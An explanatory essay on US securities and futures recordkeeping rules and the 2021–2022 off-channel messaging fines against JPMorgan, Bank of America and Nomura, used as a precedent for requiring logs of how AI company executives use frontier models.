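# Wall Street's off-channel messaging fines as a precedent for recording how AI executives use frontier models

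## What US financial firms must record, and why anyone would ask the same of AI executives

From December 2021 to January 2025, US regulators fined banks, brokers and investment advisers because staff, including senior managers, did business over WhatsApp, Signal and personal texts that their firms did not keep. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, brought the cases. Lawyers call these off-channel communications, meaning messages sent by a method the firm has not approved and does not archive. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have a comparable gap in oversight. Their leaders can use the strongest models, including versions never released to the public, and the staff who run the logs of that use answer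 to those leaders. Financial firms' legal duty to keep records covers senior people too, which raises the question of whether a similar duty could cover AI executives.

A chief executive who plans something improper has usually needed other people's help, such as a lawyer to draft the papers, an analyst to run the numbers or an engineer to change the system. Any of them can refuse or testify later. When a model does the same work, the only trace is the log of what the executive asked for and what came back. If the executive can have that log switched off or edited, an outsider may never learn what happened. Asking for these records doesn't assume that AI executives misbehave, just as finance law requires brokers to keep all traders' messages without assuming that bankers misbehave.

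### Which messages a firm must keep

Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 now requires exchanges, broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves), clearing agencies, credit rating agencies and several other kinds of firm to make and keep whatever records the SEC prescribes by rule. The SEC must judge the records necessary or appropriate in the public interest, for the protection of investors, or to further the Act's other purposes. This loose test lets the SEC change the required records without going back to Congress.

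Rule 17a-4, which dates from 1948, lists the records that broker-dealers must preserve. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Paragraph (b)(4) requires a broker-dealer to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all it sends, including internal memoranda, if they relate to "its business as such". The firm must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

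The paragraph contains no list of devices and no exemption by rank. A chief executive's text to a deputy about a deal falls under it as squarely as a junior broker's email to a client. The limit lies in the words "business as such", and lawyers now dispute how far those words reach, both for casual texts and for prompts typed into AI tools. Speech mostly escapes. A phone call leaves nothing to preserve unless someone records it, and the paragraph expressly covers recordings only where the law on security-based swaps requires a dealer to keep them. (A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate or a share price.)

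Investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, have a narrower duty than broker-dealers. Rule 204-2(a)(7), in the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, covers only written communications about recommendations and advice, movements of money or securities, orders to buy or sell, and investment performance. If two partners at an advisory firm texted each other about a merger of their own business, paragraph (a)(7) would not cover the texts, though the same exchange at a broker-dealer might well be covered. Anyone drafting a rule for AI executives would face the same choice between a broad phrase, which covers more but has no clear limit, and a closed list, which is easier to follow but also easier to get around.

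The CFTC's rules go further in one respect, because they are meant to let an investigator reconstruct a trade from its first phone call. Regulation 23.202, in the eCFR's *Reporting, Recordkeeping, and Daily Trading Records Requirements for Swap Dealers*, requires firms that deal in swaps to keep a record of all oral and written communications about quotes, bids, offers, instructions, trading and prices that lead to a swap, whether by telephone, voicemail, chat room, mobile device or any other electronic medium. They must also record the time of each quote to the nearest minute.

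The adjacent Regulation 23.201 requires a swap dealer to keep the minutes, handouts and presentations from its governing body's meetings, its business and strategic plans for the trading unit, and job descriptions setting out each officer's and director's authority. The definition of "governing body" includes a chief executive as well as a board. A swap dealer must keep these records of how senior people run the business whether or not any trade went wrong.

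Regulation 1.35 covers the futures business more widely, and its requirements vary by role. Under the version the CFTC adopted in December 2015, firms that take customers' futures orders and hold their money must keep both spoken and written communications leading to a trade. Brokers who introduce customers to those firms must do the same if they have earned more than $5 million from that work over three years. Smaller introducing brokers and most registered exchange members must keep only the written communications. Exchange members that don't have to register, typically businesses that hedge their own costs, must keep only records of the transactions themselves and may leave out SMS texts.

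This grading followed a rule that had not worked. In 2012 the CFTC told firms to keep every communication that led to a trade in a form searchable by transaction. Firms answered that they could not tie each text message to a particular deal, and the 2015 version no longer required pre-trade messages to be searchable that way. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted for the change but found it "puzzling" that unregistered members could discard ordinary SMS texts yet had to keep iPhone messages, on the ground that internet-based messages are easier to store. AI use should be easier to log than either kind of message, because the developer's servers run the model and can record each use as it happens, whereas a financial firm has no such control over a trader's phone.

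Regulation 1.31, in the eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, sets the CFTC's retention periods, which are shorter for speech than for writing.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | Communications covered | Speech | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Broker-dealers | All that relate to "business as such" | Certain recorded swap calls | 3 years |
| SEC Rule 204-2(a)(7) | Investment advisers | Written, on four subjects | No | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year |
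| CFTC Regulation 1.35(a), 2015 text | Futures firms and exchange members | Those leading to a trade, graded by role | Larger intermediaries, and floor brokers who trade for others | 5 years; 1 year for speech |
| CFTC Regulation 23.202(a)(1) | Swap dealers | Those leading to a swap | Yes | 5 years; 1 year for speech |

### How firms must store the records, and who can hand them over

A duty to keep records achieves little if the firm can quietly alter them. From 1997 the SEC required any broker-dealer that stored its records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). When it proposed relaxing the rule, the SEC (2021) explained that it had written it with optical disks in mind, which nobody could change once a firm had burned data onto them. In 2003 the SEC also accepted systems that blocked changes through a combination of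 hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. Five trade associations had petitioned in 2017 for looser standards, like those the CFTC had just adopted. In its 2021 proposal, the SEC kept its technical standard and added a second way to meet it.

The SEC (2022) adopted the audit-trail option in a final rule that broker-dealers had to follow from May 2023, and Rule 17a-4(f) still had both options in July 2026. A firm may keep using WORM storage, or it may use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must record every change or deletion, when it was made, who made it, if a person did, and enough further data to re-create the original record. An employee at a firm with an audit trail can therefore delete a message from the working file, but the system must show the deletion and be able to restore the message. Either kind of system must automatically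 check that it is storing records completely and accurately, have a backup, and be able to export records in a form that people can read and ordinary software can open.

Advisers and futures firms have more latitude. An adviser needs procedures that reasonably protect electronic records from loss, alteration and destruction and limit who can access them. Regulation 1.31 requires futures firms to have controls that ensure their records are authentic and reliable, and to keep an up-to-date inventory of the systems that hold the information needed to produce those records.

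Besides storing records, a broker-dealer must furnish "legible, true, complete, and current copies" promptly when an SEC representative asks, under Rule 17a-4(j). The SEC also used to require each firm with electronic records to engage an outside party who could download them and had promised in writing to do so for regulators if the firm failed to. In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the outside party with a senior officer of the firm, after commenters complained that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats".

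NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, objected to the proposal, defending the outsider as an "independent means to access records" that gave firms a reason to cooperate from the start. 17a-4, LLC also argued for keeping the role, though it had a business interest in doing so because it serves as the outside party for client firms. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, objected to the proposed requirement that the officer have the knowledge and credentials to produce the records without relying on anyone else at the firm. It called it unrealistic to expect someone senior in a large organisation to hold every password.

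The final rule lets a firm choose either an unaffiliated outsider or a member of its own senior management. An officer who takes on the role signs the promise to regulators and may work through up to three named specialists who report to the officer directly or indirectly. The officer may also appoint up to two deputies, but remains responsible for the promise whatever the deputies and specialists do. The SEC disagreed with SIFMA on one point, saying the officer should have information about every place where the firm stores its records, even if only through a document that lists them.

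A broker-dealer may therefore run its own archive today, under its own executive, with no outsider having independent access. As in the AI companies, people who answer to the leadership look after the records. But the broker-dealer's archive also has required minimum contents, storage that either prevents changes or exposes them, and a named person whom the regulator can call on. It is doubtful that these safeguards are enough when the records are about the leaders themselves, and NCC Group's argument for an outsider seems stronger there than it was for routine brokerage files.

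No storage standard can preserve a message that never enters the archive. An audit trail shows when somebody has deleted an archived message, but it contains no trace of one that was sent from a private phone and never archived. All the off-channel cases involve messages missing from the archive in this way, and an executive who ran a copy of a model outside the logged system would leave the same gap in the record.

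### Why the regulators need not prove fraud

Financial firms cannot opt out of these rules and stay in business. With narrow exceptions, the Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to register. Under section 17(b), a registered firm's records are open "at any time, or from time to time" to reasonable examinations by the SEC, which needs neither a suspicion of wrongdoing nor a subpoena. Records that firms keep under CFTC rules are open to the Justice Department as well as the CFTC, and the firm pays to produce them. A swap dealer with its main office abroad must provide them in the United States within 72 hours of a request. An ordinary company, by contrast, can set its own deletion schedule for most internal messages until it has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation, and a government agency generally has to open a case before it can read them.

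Breaching the recordkeeping duty also requires no particular state of mind. Suppose a managing director at a broker-dealer texts a colleague from a private phone about the pricing of a bond sale, and the firm keeps no copy. To show a breach, the SEC must establish that the firm is a broker-dealer, that the message related to its business as such, and that the firm did not preserve it. The SEC need not show that anyone meant to hide anything, that the pricing was improper or that a client lost money, so a firm can break the law over a message that hurt nobody. Intent and harm affect the size of the penalty. A fraud case under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, is far harder to bring, because the agency must prove a deception that mattered to investors and that the defendant acted knowingly or at least recklessly.

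Rule 17a-4 places the duty on the firm, so when the managing director in the example broke company policy, it was the company that broke the rule. The law reaches managers mainly through a separate offence, failure to supervise. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC sanction a firm that did not reasonably supervise a person under its control who committed a violation, and a companion provision extends this to individual supervisors. The firm or supervisor has a defence if there were procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable, and if the supervisor carried them out with no reason to think that others were ignoring them. A written ban on WhatsApp that everyone on the trading floor disregards will not meet that test, especially if the supervisor uses WhatsApp too. The CFTC's Regulation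 166.3 similarly requires registrants to supervise diligently.

Examiners arrive after the event, and preserved records are their main means of checking whether a firm obeyed the other rules. When the SEC amended the electronic storage rules for funds and advisers, it called recordkeeping "a key part" of its regulatory program because it allows the agency to monitor what those firms do. If a firm could choose which messages to keep, examiners would see only the firm's selection. A missing record does damage whatever it contained, since nobody can check afterwards whether it was harmless. This is the best justification for punishing firms simply for failing to keep records, and it largely applies to AI too, because an executive's unlogged session with a powerful model would be just as impossible to check.

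In 2015 the CFTC cut back its recordkeeping rule, Regulation 1.35, accepting that there may be a trade-off between lighter burdens and the records it needs for market surveillance and enforcement. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, concluded that the costs of parts of the 2012 rule might exceed the benefits for some market participants. The CFTC eased the requirements for farmers, energy producers and other businesses that trade mainly to hedge, and kept the heaviest duties on the intermediaries who handle other people's orders and money. No commenter told it that the relief would weaken oversight. The same approach at an AI company would put the heaviest duties on the few people who have the widest access to unreleased models and the fewest colleagues able to check what they do, with much lighter duties for everyone else.

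## JPMorgan, 2021: how regulators found the managers' missing messages

On 17 December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of the largest US bank, agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages staff had exchanged on their own phones. The same day the CFTC fined the firm and two affiliated swap dealers another $75 million. SEC officials called their penalty the agency's largest for recordkeeping to date, according to *The J.P. Morgan Scandal and What It Means for the Future* (Arnston, 2022), a law review case study. Morgan Stanley had paid $15 million in 2006 after an earlier review of the industry's records, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines*.

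Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings, but JPMorgan had to admit the facts to both agencies and acknowledge that it had broken the law. That makes the two orders better evidence than most settlements, although lawyers on each side negotiated them and no judge tested the findings. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice that listed companies file about significant events, described the matter more mildly to shareholders. It reported a finding that the firm "did not maintain copies of certain communications", but mentioned neither the managers nor the admissions.

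### How the messages came to light

The CFTC learned of the private texts while investigating some of JPMorgan's trading. It had subpoenaed the bank for certain communications, and a third party then gave its enforcement staff messages showing that JPMorgan traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp. Some of those messages fell within the subpoenas. According to the CFTC (2021), when its staff raised this with the bank, JPMorgan replied that it was aware of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved channels.

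The SEC's order covers January 2018 to November 2020, when JPMorgan was receiving subpoenas and voluntary requests in numerous SEC investigations and often answered them without searching employees' personal devices. SEC staff similarly discovered the missing messages by obtaining texts with JPMorgan employees from third parties that the bank itself had not produced. When asked, the bank's lawyers confirmed that it had not collected or produced any texts sent through unapproved channels, as Arnston recounts. JPMorgan began handing over such messages about a year after the first subpoena, but it could never produce some of them because they had been deleted and could not be recovered. *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the SEC press release announcing the settlement, reports that the bank acknowledged its failures had kept evidence from investigators for long periods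 and in some instances permanently.

According to *SEC And CFTC Bring $200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution* (2021), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the outside copies came to light through subpoenas to third parties in other investigations. The agencies wrote in their orders only that they had obtained the copies.

Either way, the discovery relied on every participant in a text conversation having a copy. If a trader texts a client and a regulator later collects messages from both the bank and the client, any text found only in the client's set shows that the bank's archive is incomplete. The comparison fails if the client has deleted the text, or if the regulator never has a reason to ask the client for anything. It also can't expose a chat among colleagues, which comes to light only when someone searches the colleagues' own phones. Neither agency credited a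 routine inspection with the discovery when it announced its case, although the CFTC dated the practice to at least July 2015.

A regulator of AI companies would rarely have a second copy to compare. When an executive uses the company's own model, the request and the answer are both on the company's servers, with no duplicate on a client's phone. An outside copy would exist only if the executive had used another company's model or sent the result to someone outside. JPMorgan's case therefore supports giving a copy of the log, from the start, to someone who doesn't answer to the executive.

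Around the middle of 2021, JPMorgan ordered traders, bankers, financial advisers and even some branch employees to search their personal phones, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Staff Irked Over Order to Save Texts on Personal Phones*. They had to check texts, WhatsApp and WeChat back to the start of 2018 and save anything related to work until the legal department told them otherwise. The bank warned of "consequences" for anyone who did not comply. In August it disclosed in a regulatory filing that it was answering requests about unapproved messaging and discussing a resolution, as Bloomberg reported in *JPMorgan Faces Regulatory Requests Over Message Preservation* (2021).

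A search of this kind is weak evidence of what once existed. Employees who had broken the rules decided which of their own messages counted as work, on phones the bank did not control, up to three and a half years after the event. The bank had few alternatives because it had no right to seize private phones. Archiving would have avoided the problem by copying each message when it was sent, before anyone had a reason to delete it.

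### How much business ran through private phones

In its order, the SEC gave the example of a 20-person trading desk whose members exchanged at least 1,100 messages in a WhatsApp group. It also cited an executive director, a rank just below managing director, who exchanged more than 2,400 texts in a year, or roughly ten every working day. The SEC counted over 21,000 messages about a single client's business.

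SEC officials told reporters that they knew of more than 100 people and tens of thousands of messages that had bypassed the bank's surveillance. The messages concerned company business, client meetings, investment strategies and market commentary. The CFTC counted thousands of messages in the commodities and swaps businesses that the bank should have kept.

These figures are minimums, because they count only what investigators recovered. Nobody knows how many messages were lost, so the figures can't show what share of the bank's business had moved to private phones. They do show that the problem went beyond a few careless juniors. JPMorgan admitted that the failures were firm-wide and that nobody hid them within the firm. Dozens of managing directors took part, along with senior supervisors whose job was to enforce the policy.

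### Why the ban did not work

JPMorgan's written policy prohibited staff from doing business on unapproved channels and named WhatsApp as one of them. The bank trained its staff on the policy, and every year they attested that they were complying.

The ban's first weakness was that the bank could not see when employees broke it. Banks search their employees' phone calls, emails and instant messages for signs of misconduct, but only on systems they control. WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, so a compliance department cannot read them in transit. American Banker's *JPMorgan puts senior credit trader on leave over WhatsApp use* reports that banks also find it hard to outlaw the app altogether, because employees use it to talk to friends and organise their social lives. The bank's best source of information about private texting was therefore the yearly attestation, which employees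 signed about their own conduct. Someone who had texted clients all year could either report themselves or sign a false statement, and neither the attestation nor training gave the bank an independent way to detect the false ones.

Managers' behaviour weakened the attestation further. A supervisor who receives business texts on a private phone knows that a subordinate is breaking the policy, but cannot report it without reporting themselves. A WhatsApp message from the boss also suggests to the subordinate that the written rule does not apply in practice.

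In January 2020, JPMorgan put a senior credit trader of almost 20 years' service on leave. It later dismissed him for creating a WhatsApp group and discussing market chatter in it with other trading staff. The bank also cut the bonuses of more than a dozen others, which angered subordinates who had followed the trader's lead, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Fires Credit Trader, Cuts Staff Bonuses on WhatsApp Use* (2020). The SEC's order named nobody, but it may describe the same group, because the WhatsApp group in the order had portfolio trading (the trade of whole baskets of bonds at once) in its title and the dismissed trader had overseen portfolio trading.

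The firing did not stop employees from texting about business. The SEC found that they were still doing so in November 2020, at least ten months after the bank had put the trader on leave. Some employees privately acknowledged to Bloomberg that the bank had reminded them, as the pandemic set in, not to use personal devices for business. They kept texting because it was convenient, or because it replaced the conversations they would have had across a desk. Some were tempted to comment more candidly where the bank could not see.

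Working from home probably made the problem worse, but it cannot have caused it, because the period covered by the CFTC's case begins more than four years before the pandemic. It is more troubling if people leave the recorded channel to speak freely than if they leave it for convenience, because the messages missing from the archive will then tend to be the ones an investigator would most want to read.

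The bank dismissed an executive director for moving several internal business conversations from a monitored channel to an unapproved one, and for the inappropriate content of some of the messages, according to his entry in BrokerCheck. BrokerCheck is the public database of FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises broker-dealers under the SEC. An executive with a sensitive question for an AI model would have the same incentive to use a copy that was not logged.

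The consequences for people who broke the rule were also modest. JPMorgan ousted only a few executives and disciplined many others, sometimes by lowering their bonuses. Three of the ousted executives soon had new jobs in finance, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Executives Ousted in a $200 Million Probe Land New Jobs* (2022). The law professor Adam Pritchard told Bloomberg a new employer might reason that the candidate had committed a regulatory violation but had not stolen from customers.

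By then neither agency had sanctioned any individual, and the firm's shareholders had borne the full cost of the fines. The SEC could have tried to sanction individuals, because its legal theory treated employees who texted as having aided and abetted the firm's violation. It faulted the firm for not supervising them well enough to prevent this. It also found that the firm had violated the rules "willfully", which in this part of securities law means that the firm intended the acts, whether or not it knew they were illegal.

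### Whether the lost messages mattered

The SEC did not accuse JPMorgan of using private messages to cheat clients. Critics can fairly call $200 million a large fine for chats that may have been harmless. An early review of the credit trader's WhatsApp group found no improper activity beyond the use of WhatsApp, according to a person familiar with the review.

The agencies argued that the missing messages had limited what their investigators could do. Sanjay Wadhwa, then deputy director of enforcement at the SEC, said the failures had hindered several investigations and forced his staff to take extra steps. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example of violations committed over unofficial channels. When the SEC announced the case, it did not name the hindered investigations or identify any that failed for lack of evidence, so the public cannot judge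 how serious the damage was.

Levine (2021), in *JPMorgan Sent the Wrong Emails*, a Bloomberg column on finance, doubted that the group chats were full of crimes but added that "we have no way of knowing". The SEC therefore cannot show that its penalty was proportionate to any harm, and the bank cannot show that there was none. The delay is less open to dispute, because JPMorgan admitted that investigators had waited for evidence that a working archive would have supplied promptly. The wait also gave people time to delete messages.

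### What the bank had to change

Besides paying fines, JPMorgan agreed to undertakings, the remedial steps a firm promises in a settlement. The most important was to hire an outside compliance consultant, whose work the audit committee of the parent company's board would oversee. Audit committees of listed US companies consist of independent directors, so the consultant would answer to people outside management. This matters when managers are among those who broke the rule.

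The consultant had to review the bank's policies and training on keeping electronic messages found on personal devices. Employees would now certify every quarter that they were complying. This was the weakest of the changes, since a quarterly signature depends on the signer's honesty just as much as a yearly one does. It may still help a little, because it reminds people of the rule more often and makes it harder for an employee who has signed four false statements in a year to plead ignorance.

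The consultant also had to assess the bank's surveillance and the technology it was introducing to keep business messages, which addressed the blind spot more directly. If staff can text clients through an app that archives a copy, they have one less reason to use a private channel. Surveillance of approved systems doesn't cover private phones, but it can pick up signs that a conversation has moved to one, such as an email that ends with a promise to continue on WhatsApp. Neither measure would detect two colleagues who start on private phones and never mention it on approved systems.

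The consultant also had to examine how the bank disciplined employees who broke the policy, including whether it had punished people consistently across levels of seniority. The subordinates who lost bonus money in 2020 had complained about a similar inconsistency. If a bank fines the traders who joined a chat but spares managing directors who ran similar ones, staff learn that rank protects people. A bank also has a commercial reason to spare its most senior people, because they bring in the most business, but an outsider who compares the penalties can make it harder to do so quietly.

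The settlement let JPMorgan decide the punishments, but the bank had to report discipline over private messaging to the SEC for two years, and a further review would follow after one year. These terms became the model for later cases. From 2021 to 2024, the SEC settled with 77 FINRA members on consistent undertakings, according to FINRA's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*. By January 2025, the SEC had dropped the consultant and the discipline reports from new settlements, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms*. But that April it refused to release 16 firms that had already agreed to those requirements, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025).

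An AI company's board could adopt two of these ideas without waiting for a regulator to require them. It could have an outsider review the leaders' use of models and report to independent directors, and check whether the company treats a senior person's unlogged session as seriously as an engineer's. JPMorgan adopted its version only after investigators had found the missing texts in other people's possession.

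When the SEC announced the settlement, it said it had opened investigations into record preservation at other financial firms. It published an email address for firms that believed they had the same problem, and Gurbir Grewal, its director of enforcement, urged them to come forward before the agency found them.

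## Bank of America, 2022: a manager who told his traders to delete messages

By the time JPMorgan settled in December 2021, Bank of America had known for about three years that its staff were texting about business. In 2018 it reviewed eleven employees' use of unapproved channels and found hundreds of messages involving a managing director who co-headed its global rates trading. It told the CFTC about that review only after the agency had raised the problem twice, in May and October 2021. On 27 September 2022 the CFTC fined the bank $100 million, the largest of the eleven penalties it announced that day. The SEC fined the bank another $125 million, according to Banking Dive.

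Much of the CFTC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, resembles the JPMorgan findings. Managers ignored the bank's written ban, and investigators learned of the private messages from a third party. The difference is that the head of one Bank of America swaps desk, the CFTC found, told his traders to delete what they had written. JPMorgan's staff mostly used private phones out of habit, and their managers joined in.

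### How the desk's messages disappeared

From around autumn 2015, some of the desk's traders used ordinary text messages for a group chat. In 2020 the bank began issuing phones with approved messaging, but traders on the desk kept using their own phones. In December 2020 one of them wrote to another employee, "We use WhatsApp all the time", and added that they regularly deleted their conversations.

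Around the turn of 2021, the desk head, a managing director, told several subordinates to move their texts to WhatsApp. He reminded them to delete messages routinely, as he did, and repeated the instruction more often as the first quarter went on. On a Sunday morning at the end of February, he phoned a broker at an outside firm and asked him to delete their messages and to pass the request to a co-worker who had been messaging another of the bank's traders. The broker deleted his own messages with the desk head.

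In early March the desk head moved that broker to Signal, an encrypted app that can erase messages on a timer. He texted "no more sms" and "delete all" to a broker at a different firm. He also started a Signal group with three of his traders and had one of them set its messages to delete automatically after a day.

The bank already knew in March that the CFTC was investigating trading on the desk. The CFTC did not say in its order that the desk head knew, so his motive can only be inferred, though the timing looks suspicious.

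In May 2021 CFTC staff told the bank they wanted to interview him about off-channel messages. Around the same time he switched off the timer and began telling his traders to use the bank's monitored channels. The Signal group still exchanged about 250 more messages between late May and early August, including some from traders asking him to approve or advise on trades. The group closed in August. He kept supervising the desk until he resigned in 2022.

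Investigators could count those 250 messages only because the timer was off by then. No messages in the chat survive from the nearly three months before, when the timer was running. The surviving messages are also a poor guide to what the traders wrote earlier, because the manager had probably learned by the time they were sent that someone might read them.

### What the bank admitted

Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the findings about the deletions, the calls to brokers and the desk head staying in charge, and it promised not to dispute them in public. The CFTC's order does not name or charge the desk head or include his side of events, so this account is the regulator's. It is fairly strong evidence because it quotes some of the messages, but no judge has tested it.

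The bank did admit that traders on the desk kept using unapproved channels for several months after the May warning. It also admitted that business messages had been routinely deleted from some employees' phones, so it could not confirm that it had fully answered the CFTC's earlier subpoenas. The bank had been slow to produce at least one subpoenaed message because it did not collect its traders' private messages.

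The bank's reviews included the personal devices of thirty employees. The vast majority had used texts or other unapproved methods to message colleagues and people at other firms, in breach of its policy. The reviews also pointed to dozens more employees, including numerous supervisors and managing directors. The CFTC did not explain how the bank chose the thirty. If it began with people already under suspicion, the result does not show how common the practice was across the workforce.

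Bank of America's CFTC fine was larger than the $75 million that seven of the other banks each paid, but the deleted messages may not explain the difference. Banking Dive thought the findings that Bank of America and Nomura would not admit had probably raised their penalties. Nomura, a Japanese bank whose traders had also deleted messages, paid the CFTC only $50 million, and the agency did not break down either bank's fine.

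Citi paid far less for losing records by accident. In 2020 the CFTC announced that the bank would pay $4.5 million because a known design flaw in its archive had deleted millions of audio files. Some of the recordings were under subpoena, and Citi had assured investigators that it was keeping them. That case involved one faulty system, while the 2022 fines covered years of messaging across whole firms, so the difference doesn't show how much intent added to the fines.

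### The Nomura trader who deleted messages under investigation

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Nomura Global Financial Products Inc.*, issued the same day, describes a more direct attempt to defeat an investigation. In March 2019 CFTC staff asked several Nomura traders to preserve communications on their personal devices. A senior trader ("Trader A" in the order) then deleted messages covered by the request and falsely testified under oath that he had complied. He also encouraged colleagues, including the head of his desk, to delete theirs, and some traders did. Nomura neither admitted nor denied these findings.

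A sample of thirty employees' devices showed the firm that the vast majority of the thirty had broken its policy, and their messages led to hundreds more employees. Nomura had told the CFTC about remedial steps in 2019, but the texting continued until at least September 2021.

In September 2026, the compliance news site GRIP's *Swaps trader penalized for deleting messages* described a settlement between the CFTC and a managing director who traded dollar swaps at an unnamed investment bank. This case is separate from the Bank of America one, although the description would also fit the desk head there. Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime* identifies the managing director as John Patrick Gorman III of Nomura. The CFTC had sued Gorman in February 2021, and his postings, the dates and the trade at issue match those of Trader A.

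In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. John Patrick Gorman III* (2021), the CFTC alleged that Gorman manipulated a price in February 2015. A bond issuer was about to agree a swap with his bank, and the terms depended on a price shown on a particular screen. According to the complaint, Gorman sold into a rising market from Tokyo to push that price down, which made the swap more profitable for the bank and more expensive for the issuer. He and the head of the desk discussed the trade by text on their own phones, although both generally had recorded lines and retained chat at their desks.

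In 2013, CFTC staff questioned Gorman about messages on his work devices when he testified in an earlier manipulation investigation. The agency alleged, on belief rather than direct evidence, that he moved business to a private phone partly because of this. If so, recording had an unwelcome side effect, because knowing that regulators read the archive gave him a motive to keep his messages out of it.

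Gorman learned of the preservation request on 16 March 2019. Two days later, according to the complaint, he told the head of the desk that he had deleted his WhatsApp, and advised him to do the same and to suggest it to the traders in New York. An image of Gorman's phone from 24 April contained all but one of his texts with a colleague about the 2015 trade. In the missing text, he said he wanted a broker who could "move the screen the quickest". The CFTC quoted it, so a copy must have survived elsewhere, most likely on the colleague's phone.

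### What an individual pays for destroying messages

The CFTC sued Gorman on three counts, two concerning manipulation and one alleging false statements in a May 2019 letter from his lawyer and in his sworn testimony that November. No count was for the deletion itself. The request to preserve his messages was voluntary, and the duty to keep business records fell on his employer. To win on false statements, the agency had to show that he told it something false or misleading about a material fact, and that he knew or reasonably should have known this. Someone who deleted the same messages and then admitted it would not have faced that count.

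A harsher law, Section 1519 of the federal criminal code, carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying records with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. But only the Justice Department can prosecute under it, and prosecutors must prove that intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

Gorman settled for $90,000 about seven and a half years after the deletions. The court order dismissed the manipulation charges with prejudice, so the CFTC cannot bring them again, and no court decided whether he had manipulated the price. David Miller, the CFTC's director of enforcement, said the agency had "zero tolerance" for false statements to its staff. He had announced in March 2026 that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over", according to Mondaq's *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit*, so punishing lies to investigators evidently remains a priority under a more lenient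 policy.

A penalty of that size is a weak deterrent for a senior trader. Someone who expects a manipulation case may decide that deleting the evidence is worth the risk of a modest fine years later. It is unclear whether the lost messages weakened the case against Gorman, because investigators recovered several of the most important texts.

### How far up the evasion went

In *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, Goldsmith Romero (2022), one of the commissioners who approved the eleven settlements, wrote that the misconduct was "directed or sanctioned by senior bank executives". She described tens of thousands of messages as intentional attempts to hide information from compliance departments and regulators, and said some executives had lied to the CFTC and the SEC. She called on the banks' top executives to replace a culture of evasion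 with one of compliance.

The Bank of America order supports a narrower claim, because it describes one managing director instructing a handful of traders and two outside brokers, and contains no finding that anyone above him ordered or approved the deletions. Elsewhere in the bank, the CFTC found that private messaging was common at every level and that employees did not hide it from one another, which fits poorly with a plan to deceive the compliance department. The only person the CFTC accused of lying in the Nomura order was a trader.

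Goldsmith Romero may have drawn on nonpublic investigation files from all eleven cases. The word "sanctioned" also has some support, because Bank of America left the desk head in charge after the CFTC had told it about his messaging. But neither Bank of America nor Nomura admitted the findings that best support her reading. Eight days earlier, she had called for more admissions in CFTC settlements.

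Her fellow commissioner Kristin Johnson was more measured. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Orders*, Johnson (2022) attributed the problem to employees who broke the rules and managers who did not supervise them diligently, and said convenient new apps added to the difficulty. She supported the fines but doubted they would be enough, and urged the CFTC to "think hard about additional policies" to deter such conduct.

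The difference between the two readings matters for any rule about AI executives, because supervision from above can, in principle, deal with a desk head who hides messages, if his superiors want to know, but not with a chief executive who does the same. The Bank of America order is evidence about a manager in the middle of a hierarchy, though a reader who relies only on Goldsmith Romero's summary might take it as proof about more senior executives.

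### When the supervisor is the one avoiding the record

The recording duty did not stop the desk head, and his rank made it easier to evade, because a trader who wanted to follow the bank's policy had to disobey him. The bank had given the desk compliant phones but did not adequately check whether anyone used them.

The recordkeeping duty did, however, let the CFTC act without knowing what the traders had written on Signal between March and May 2021. To show failure to supervise, it needed to prove only that the system of supervision was inadequate, not that an underlying violation had occurred. Nomura settled over its records in 2022 for $50 million, while the manipulation case against its trader, which depended on what he had said and intended, lasted until 2026 and ended with the manipulation charges dismissed.

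The duty also meant that the desk head could not keep his messages out of the record without asking three traders and two brokers to go along with him, and any of them could have kept a copy or talked to investigators. Recorded channels also sometimes captured people switching to unrecorded ones. Before the 2015 trade, Gorman began a sentence to a colleague on a recorded line, broke off and said, "I'll call you on your cell."

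An executive who wanted to use an AI model off the record might need only one engineer to set up an account that did not log its sessions. Like the desk's traders, that engineer would be taking an improper instruction from someone senior. The log would therefore have to record changes to its own settings, including any exemption for an account, and the outsider who receives the log would have to see those entries too.

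The bank also handled the warning poorly. It knew from May 2021 that the CFTC wanted to question the desk head about private messaging, and it could have removed him from his supervisory role while it investigated. It began its broader review only after a second warning in October. The penalty fell on the firm, more than a year after the first warning, so it put little pressure on anyone to act against a senior employee in the meantime.

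The settlement was meant to shorten that delay. Like JPMorgan, the bank had to review its past discipline and report new cases for two years. The CFTC required those reports within ten days in most cases, and at least 48 hours before the bank filed notice of a dismissal. The bank also had to consider physical limits, such as restrictions on the trading floor.

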